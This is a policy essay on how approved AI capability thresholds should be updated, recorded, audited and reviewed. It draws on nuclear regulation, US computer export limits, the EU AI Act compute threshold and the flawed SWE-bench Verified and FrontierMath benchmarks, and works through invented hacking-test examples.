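Section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations includes a test that catches small changes as they add up. It applies to the computer models that calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would become if a reactor lost its coolant. The calculated peak must not exceed 2,200 °F. An operator has to estimate the effect of every change to the model and every error found in it. A change or error is significant if the new peak differs by more than 50 °F from the figure the last acceptable model gave, or if the absolute sizes of successive changes and errors add up to more than 50 °F. The operator must then report to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. It reports smaller changes once a year.

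Suppose four corrections change the calculated peak temperature by +28, −24, +15 and −17 °F. The absolute changes add up to 84 °F, and their running total passes 50 °F at the second correction, when it reaches 52 °F. The net change is only +2 °F, which makes the model look almost unchanged.

The absolute total is the better warning for two reasons. First, each of the four figures is an estimate, and their errors may not cancel even though the figures do. If each could be wrong by 10 °F in either direction and the errors are independent, the net change could be wrong by about 20 °F, ten times its own size. Second, the offsets may hold only for the accident that the operator analyzed. Two corrections that offset each other in that accident could both add heat in a different one.

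Unlike the screening questions in section 50.59, the comparison starts from the last acceptable model rather than the most recent change, so a series of small changes can't reset the starting point.

The same approach works for an AI threshold if the developer expresses every change as a number of tasks, including changes that don't alter the written value. In the next table, a plus sign means a model can be more capable before the duty begins. The numbers continue the invented hacking example.

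| Change since the last approval | Effect | Net total | Absolute total | Loosening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new trial lowers the value from 20 to 17 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Testers repair the test, and a model kept out of the conversion shows that the new value is one task too lenient | +1 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| A correction to the scoring software lowers every model's score by one task, and the value stays the same | +1 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
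| A second conversion is also one task too lenient | +1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The trial gave good evidence that the threshold should be stricter, but by the end, three technical changes have undone that tightening without new evidence about danger. The net total is zero, so the threshold appears to be exactly as strict as the one the approving body accepted. If an absolute total above four tasks required a report, the developer would have to make one after the third change.

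The absolute total doesn't distinguish a dangerous series of changes from a cautious one, so two well-supported reductions of three tasks would also require a report. That is acceptable if the report only prompts someone to look more closely, but it would be a bad reason to suspend the rule. The approving body should therefore also track the last column and require fresh approval when its value passes a limit, perhaps two tasks. The body could exclude a return to a value it has already accepted if new trials support the return. None of the three increases in the table had that support.

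### What each entry should contain

The update record has to let someone who was not involved in the update repeat the calculation and see what has changed since the last approval. The example below is the entry for the second trial, with invented dates and details.

| Field | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and dates | Entry 1; trial ended February 20, calculated March 3, published and in force March 4 | Whether entries are missing or the developer delayed one |
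| Event | The second trial was completed | Whether the rule required or allowed a calculation |
| Versions | Rule 1, method 1, test 2, harness 3, with a link to each and a code that identifies the exact file | Whether anyone has replaced a document since |
| Old and new values | 20 tasks; 17 tasks | Whether the new value is within the bounds |
| Evidence | Raw results for all 212 participants, including nine excluded, with reasons | Whether the developer left out unwelcome results |
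| Derivation | Amateurs begin to succeed with a model that solves 21 tasks (95% interval 19 to 23); 21 − 4 = 17 | Whether the formula gives the stated value |
| Direction and size | Tightening by three tasks | Whether the developer has described the change correctly |
| Running totals | Net −3; absolute 3; loosening 0 | How far the threshold has moved since the last approval |
| Models affected | One unreleased model, which solved 18 tasks, now needs safeguards | Who gains or loses from the change |
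| Changes to the text | None; otherwise a redline and a list of each material change with its direction | Whether wording has changed along with the number |
| People | Who calculated the value, who repeated the calculation, and whether either works on a model awaiting release | Whether anyone had a personal interest in the result |
| Status | In force; later marked as replaced, suspended or reversed | Which value applied on a given day |

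Version numbers alone are not enough to identify a document. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text under the same name. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but in one case Meta narrowed the scope of its whole policy from models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones to only those that exceeded them. The identifying code in the table, called a hash, is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so changing even a comma changes the string.

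The developer must also keep the old documents available. Anthropic's compliance document has a changelog that describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Readers can see the changes Anthropic reports but can't compare the texts. The approving body should hold its own copy of every version of a threshold, so that the record survives a website redesign or the sale of the company.

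If evidence is too dangerous to publish, the public entry can include a hash of the restricted file, which evaluators with clearance can later use to confirm that they checked the same file. The old and new values, the direction of the change and the running totals can nearly always be public.

Developers should have to record even small changes. If they could leave out changes below one task, the rounding in the opening example would never appear in the record.

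### Who audits the record

A team inside the company should check each entry before it takes effect, but many developers have not committed to having such a team. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored got 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. An internal team can find an arithmetic mistake quickly, but it is less well placed to tell its own management that a release must wait.

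The approving body should therefore appoint an outside auditor as well. The developer can pay the fee, as companies usually do for financial audits, but it shouldn't choose the auditor, because an auditor who wants to keep the job would then have a reason to be lenient. The auditor shouldn't have designed the method or run the trials. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the same ones may get requests for all three jobs. The approving body could reserve some evaluators for audits and use statisticians without AI expertise to repeat the calculations, since most of that work needs only the results and the formula.

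The auditor has to begin with the text and value that the approving body last approved. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text inherits every silent change as the new baseline. From that starting point, the auditor should:

1. compare the approved documents with the current ones, list every material change, and calculate what share of them the record identifies
2. recalculate each new value from the raw results, without looking at the developer's answer first
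3. rerun at least one anchor model on both versions of any test that the developer converted
4. work out the direction and size of each change independently, then rebuild the running totals
5. search release notes, software logs and trial registrations for events that should have produced an entry but didn't
6. check that models affected by each change received the safeguards that the value in force required

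The fifth step is the hardest and may matter most, because the auditor can't detect a discarded trial by checking the calculations, even if every one is correct. Finding one requires access to staff and internal systems as well as the record. Requiring the developer to register each trial before it starts would make the search much easier.

If the record is long, the auditor may want to recalculate only a sample. Suppose it has 30 entries, three of them wrong, and the auditor picks ten at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

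1 − (20 × 19 × 18)/(30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 72%

That leaves more than a one-in-four chance of missing all three. It would be safer to recalculate every loosening and conversion, and to sample only the tightenings. A yearly audit would suit a threshold that rarely moves, with an extra audit whenever the absolute total passes its limit.

Regulators and outsiders can do part of this work now, without a standing update rule. The EU's AI Office receives every updated policy from the developers that signed its code, so it could calculate each developer's silent revision rate. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs announced and unannounced edits to AI companies' policies. But neither could recalculate a threshold without the raw results.

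When the auditor's value differs from the developer's, the lower one should apply until the approving body has found the reason. A difference of one task could come from a rounding error or from an excluded group of participants, and a developer that kept a complete record should be able to show which within a few days. If it can't, the approving body should return the threshold to the last value that an auditor reproduced, unless the current value is stricter.

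## Keeping the rule from preserving outdated standards

An auditor can confirm every year that a developer has applied the approved method correctly, even as the method goes out of date. Advance approval makes this more likely because it gives both sides reasons to leave the method alone.

Under the workloads assumed earlier, approving a new method takes 18 person-months and checking an update takes one, so an approving body that starts to doubt a method will find it much less work to check one more update than to replace the method. The developer has built its software and trained its staff around the method, and may have planned a release that depends on it. If one of its models causes harm, the developer can also say in its defense that it followed a procedure its regulator had accepted. Reporting a weakness in the method puts that defense at risk.

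### A decay-heat formula from 1971

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because fission products continue to decay. If a pipe breaks and coolant escapes, the emergency cooling system has to remove this decay heat. Under a 1974 US rule, operators had to calculate the heat by taking the values in a standard that an American Nuclear Society committee had proposed in October 1971 and multiplying them by 1.2. According to NRC staff, this was one of about 40 features that the rule listed for such calculations.

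The extra 20% allowed for uncertainty, which later research reduced. The society had a new standard by 1979, and in December 1981 General Electric proposed using it instead. NRC's *Item C-5* records that agency staff found the new standard technically acceptable. But they let operators use it only to relax margins that the rule didn't require, because the rule still specified the 1971 values.

The NRC changed the rule on October 17, 1988. It explained in the Federal Register (1988) that fuel temperatures in an accident would be much lower than the required methods predicted, and that the excess caution was restricting some reactors and raising the cost of electricity. Operators could now use a realistic calculation if they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the safety limits.

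The old method remained legal. The NRC had asked the public whether to phase it out, and 17 of the 21 commenters who addressed the question wanted to let operators use it indefinitely. Several argued that ending it would be unfair to operators who had nothing to gain from a new analysis. The Commission agreed because it thought both methods protected the public adequately. Almost 12 years later, the NRC reported that most evaluations of emergency cooling still followed the old requirements. As of August 13, 2026, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* still gives the 1971 standard and the factor of 1.2.

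This did little harm to safety because the old method was too cautious overall, though one part of it was not cautious enough. Some approved models used the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a 1963 formula for how quickly steam and water carry heat away from the fuel, which research had shown overstated the cooling under certain conditions. The NRC stopped accepting the formula in new models under those conditions, but let operators keep it in models approved before the 1988 change because other assumptions in those models more than made up for the error. An operator loses this permission if changes to its model lower the calculated peak temperature to 50 °F or more below the 1988 figure.

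An approving body for AI could copy that condition. If it tolerates a known flaw in a hacking test because the threshold includes a margin of four tasks, it should state that it will stop tolerating the flaw when the margin shrinks.

### Charcoal tests that made filters look better

The outdated charcoal tests were more dangerous because they could overstate how well a safety system worked. Nuclear plants use charcoal filters to remove radioactive iodine from the air after an accident, and most licenses require laboratory tests of the charcoal. Charcoal holds more water when it is cooler, which makes it worse at capturing iodine. But engineers first assumed that hot, humid air was the hardest condition for a filter, so a filter could pass a hot test and still perform badly in a real accident.

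In 1982, 15 laboratories tested samples of the same charcoal under a 1979 ASTM standard and got vastly different results. The NRC told operators about the standard's faults in 1987, and in December 1989 ASTM finished a better version, which tests the charcoal at 30 °C. Many licenses still named older tests on June 3, 1999, when the NRC sent every operator a letter titled *Laboratory Testing of Nuclear-Grade Activated Charcoal*. The letter concluded that testing to any standard except the 1989 one gave no assurance that a plant met its radiation dose limits.

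The NRC was slow to issue the letter itself. Its staff had reached that conclusion by December 24, 1997, when *Laboratory Testing of Nuclear-Grade Activated Charcoal* (Callan, 1997) reported it to the Commission. A draft published two months later, *Proposed Generic Communication; Laboratory Testing of Nuclear-Grade Activated Charcoal* (NRC, 1998), would have given operators 60 days to apply for a license change, but the final letter gave them 180.

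The NRC had results for more than 50 charcoal samples, and about 15% to 20% of them had a much lower efficiency under the 1989 test than under the 1979 test. A drop that large could raise the calculated dose to control room staff to as much as twice the limit. At many plants, it could also make the dose that people outside receive through filtered air as much as 10 to 15 times as high. The NRC believed that most charcoal in use was still good enough and that a serious accident was unlikely, so it gave operators time to switch to the 1989 test.

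The old references also put operators in breach for using newer tests. Duke Power's license for its Oconee nuclear plant required a charcoal test at 130 °C, but Duke was using the 1989 standard at 30 °C, which NRC staff considered the right test. In April 1996, Duke needed an emergency license amendment to avoid a shutdown. An NRC survey found that at least a third of operators might be out of compliance, in many cases because they had adopted newer tests to get more accurate results. Operators who had used a faulty test because their license named it had broken no rule.

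At some plants, nobody could carry out the required test. The license cited an NRC guide, which cited an industry standard from 1976, which cited a military specification without giving its date. Together, these documents required the laboratory to condition the charcoal at 25 °C and then test it at 80 °C. The jump in temperature made water condense on the charcoal, and later versions of the specification required the laboratory to abandon the test when that happened.

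An AI developer could end up in Duke's position if its approved hacking test turned out to reject correct answers. A standing update rule should let the developer run a repaired test alongside the approved one without waiting for permission, and the duty should begin if a model reaches the threshold on either test. Under a similar provision in the NRC's letter, operators who wanted to use a different charcoal test needed results from at least two laboratories showing that it was at least as strict as the 1989 standard.

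### Limits on the speed of exported computers

The US government restricts exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to develop weapons. In the 1990s it measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, an American company needed a license to sell a computer faster than 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The limit for military buyers in those countries was 2,000 MTOPS.

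The following year, companies shipped several high-performance computers, without a license, to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before exporting such computers. The president could raise the computer speed at which notice was required, but had to justify the change to Congress and then wait 180 days.

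The GAO noted that the executive branch didn't announce another change to the limits until July 1999. After that they rose quickly. The license limit reached 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, and in January 2002 the president announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. An ordinary office machine could therefore be faster than one that had needed a license eight years earlier.

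The new license limit of August 2000 applied immediately, but the waiting period kept the notification limit at 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. For those six months, companies had to notify the government about computers that no longer needed a license unless an agency objected. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days (*50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*).

Raising the limit couldn't fix the measure, because buyers could link many slower computers, none of which needed a license, into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters running at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS had become an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a license. The government kept using it until February 2006, when it adopted a new formula. In the meantime, the House of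 Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer rules that Congress passed in 1997.

The GAO also criticized the justifications for raising the limits. The president's reports in 2000 discussed only some of the military uses of faster computers and didn't explain how specific uses would affect national security. In *Export Controls* (2002), the GAO asked for a more thorough analysis of the next increase, and in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), it found that the report on the new formula didn't fully meet the law's requirements either. Congress had delayed the changes without getting the analysis it wanted.

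Testimony from May 2000, also published as GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), reported that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests the limits protected at each speed. Without that explanation, officials could show that a limit did not match the market, but could not tell whether it was too high or too low for safety.

### The EU compute threshold

The EU faces a similar problem with the compute threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51 of the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The article sets no review date, and in practice the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

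The Commission's Joint Research Centre published advice on how to use this power. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is uncertain whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. One reason to lower it is that as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. But there are also two reasons to raise it: people may learn to defend themselves against models that were once dangerous, and a regulator can examine only so many models.

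On balance, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted the regulator to review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covered, how much recent models had improved and how much more efficient algorithms had become. They conceded that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, which is a good reason to review the threshold often.

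They also described an automatic alternative, an industry-wide update rule that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace the threshold would rise tenfold about every 18 months. The rule would suit a regulator who wants to watch only the newest and largest models. It would be much less suitable for controlling a particular danger, because a new model could escape the duties by being much smaller than its competitors, even if it was as dangerous as models the law had covered two years before.

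Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on September 18 on its plans for updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 9, 2026, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months.

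The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act itself in July 2026 but did not change the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, almost two years after the Act entered into force, so no delegated act had changed it by then.

The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. A low threshold is more likely to cover too many models than too few, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed number. But a threshold that covers tens of models leaves a small safety unit with less time for each, and Article 51 doesn't require the Commission to explain why it has left the number unchanged. If the article required a published decision every six months, the Commission could still keep 10^25, but it would have to give reasons that others could challenge.

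### Tests that turn out to be faulty

Some benchmarks are flawed from the start, and it can take years for anyone to notice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems checked by human developers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had scoring tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

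At least 82 problems, or about 16% of the set, are therefore faulty. A model that solved every other problem would score less than 84%, unless it happened to give the answer that a faulty test accepted. If a duty had taken effect at a score of 85%, a highly capable model might never have reached that threshold honestly, while a weaker one that had memorized the expected answers could have.

In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in an even larger share of FrontierMath's problems, 42%, 11 months after the hardest tier appeared. Epoch AI could publish a new version as soon as it was ready, and OpenAI could stop relying on SWE-bench Verified. If a law had named the original editions, developers might have had to keep reporting scores from tests they knew were wrong, as some reactor operators did with charcoal tests.

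More careful review before approval would catch some of these errors, but probably not all. People had already checked SWE-bench Verified, and faulty problems are easiest to spot once strong models keep failing them. An approving body therefore has to plan for finding faults after it has accepted a test.

### How long an approval should last

An expiry date forces the approving body to make a decision if it wants to keep a method. The cost depends on how often approvals expire and how much work each renewal takes. Consider again the ten developers who each change four thresholds twice a year. Separate reviews of 80 changes, at six person-months each, take 480 person-months. Under standing update rules, the body spends 80 person-months checking the updates and also has to renew 40 rules. If each renewal takes *R* person-months and an approval lasts *T* years, then

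yearly work = 80 + 40*R*/*T*

| Approval lasts | Each renewal repeats the full review (18 person-months) | Each renewal is a shorter review (6 person-months) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 800 | 320 |
| Two years | 440 | 200 |
| Three years | 320 | 160 |

With full reviews, a one-year limit would take much more work than approving every change separately, and a two-year limit would save very little compared with separate approvals. A shorter review is realistic only if the approving body can start from a reliable update record and the auditor's findings. Developers could reduce the work further by sharing a method. A two-year limit with a shorter review seems a sensible starting point, but models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months, so an expiry date can't be the only protection.

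Governments tend to get around an expiry date when they can't accept its consequences. The statute behind the computer export limits expired in August 2001, and presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. US law also generally keeps a federal license valid after its expiry date if the holder applied for renewal on time and the agency hasn't decided. Under a similar provision, an outdated AI threshold would stay in force until its review ended, however long that took. An approving body could instead allow a single 90-day extension.

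Lawmakers should also be careful about which provisions expire. The Commission's five-year power to change the EU compute threshold normally renews automatically. If lawmakers let it lapse, the threshold would remain at 10^25, and only new legislation could change it.

A better model is a Department of Agriculture action published in the Federal Register, which loosened two limits on milk shipments in Nebraska and western Iowa. The change applied only from September 1988 through March 1989, after which the stricter limits would return unless officials acted again. A standing update rule could treat looser AI thresholds the same way. A higher threshold would lapse after 12 months unless new trials supported it, while a lower one would stay in force.

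### Events that force a review

Between expiry dates, the approving body should have to reopen a method when certain events suggest that it no longer works. For the invented hacking test, these could be:

- an audit finds that more than 5% of the tasks reject correct answers
- the organization that maintains the test withdraws it or publishes a new edition
- a conversion misjudges the score of a model kept out of it by more than two tasks
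- a developer stops relying on the test for its own release decisions

Both faulty benchmarks would have easily met the 5% condition. The last event would have helped with the charcoal tests, because operators were quietly switching to newer tests years before the NRC's letter. After any of these events, the approving body would have 60 days to keep, amend or suspend the method and publish its reasons.

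The drawback is false alarms, because organizations that maintain tests often publish small corrections. Fully reviewing each one would use up the time the rule was supposed to save. The approving body could decide most of these cases in a page or two, as long as it answers each one.

Outsiders should be able to request a review of the method as well as a suspension, because the developer and the approving body may both prefer to overlook a problem. Anyone can already petition a US federal agency to change a rule, but the process can be slow. In 1999, a group of organizations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court found its reasons inadequate in 2007. Under the AI Act, an independent scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that leads it to designate a particular model. This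 can bring one dangerous model under the rules, but it doesn't change the general threshold.

A petition about an AI threshold should therefore have the same 60-day deadline. To limit weak petitions, the approving body could require specific evidence, such as a task that rejects a correct answer or a conversion that others can't reproduce. Some researchers would need confidential access to produce that evidence, so the body would have to grant it to more people than the developer might like.

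### Naming a method without freezing it

Dated references in the charcoal licenses tied some operators to an old test, while an undated reference to a military specification left it unclear which edition applied.

Reactor licenses like Oconee's gave the date of each method used to set operating limits, so an operator could need a license amendment to use a new version even if the NRC had already approved it. An industry proposal called TSTF-363 shortened the reference in the license to the title and number. The operator gives the exact revision and date in its Core Operating Limits Report instead. This removes the duplicate approval, but the operator may still use only versions that the NRC has approved.

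A standing update rule could name the hacking test and leave the edition to the update record. The approving body would keep a public list of accepted editions. But nobody could tell from the rule alone which edition applies, and the body could add a weak edition without the public debate that changing the rule would bring. It should therefore announce every addition and publish the anchor models' scores on the old and new editions.

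### What applies when nobody acts

Deadlines have little effect if the old threshold stays in place after they pass. If a test no longer works, the rule can treat its threshold as crossed, as in the earlier example of a saturated test.

The same default would be harsh if the test still works and the approving body has only missed a date. Developers would have to restrict harmless models because of the body's delay, and might press it to accept a poor method to end the restrictions. A gradual default would be fairer. For example, the threshold could fall by one task every three months, which would give both sides more reason to finish as time passes.

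The next example combines these provisions. The invented hacking threshold is 17 of 40 tasks, and the dates are invented too.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The approving body accepts the rule for two years | The threshold is 17 |
| August 2027 | A researcher shows that six tasks reject correct answers | The error rate is 15%, so the body has 60 days to decide |
| August to October 2027 | The developer repairs the tasks, and the anchor models put the equivalent threshold at 19 | Safeguards are compulsory for a model that solves 17 tasks on the old test or 19 on the repaired one |
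| October 2027 | The body accepts the repaired edition and converts the lower bound from 14 to 16 | The threshold is 19, and developers stop using the old test |
| January 2029 | The rule reaches its expiry date before the body has finished its review | A single 90-day extension begins, and the developer may not loosen the threshold |
| April 2029 | The body still hasn't decided | The threshold falls to 18, then to 17 in July and 16 in October |
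| January 2030 | The threshold has been at its lower bound for three months | Every new model needs safeguards until the body decides |

The developer has nine months after the extension ends before the strictest default applies, and it knows each step in advance. The approving body could still abuse its position by delaying on purpose, so the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. The court would set a deadline, but the body would still choose the threshold.
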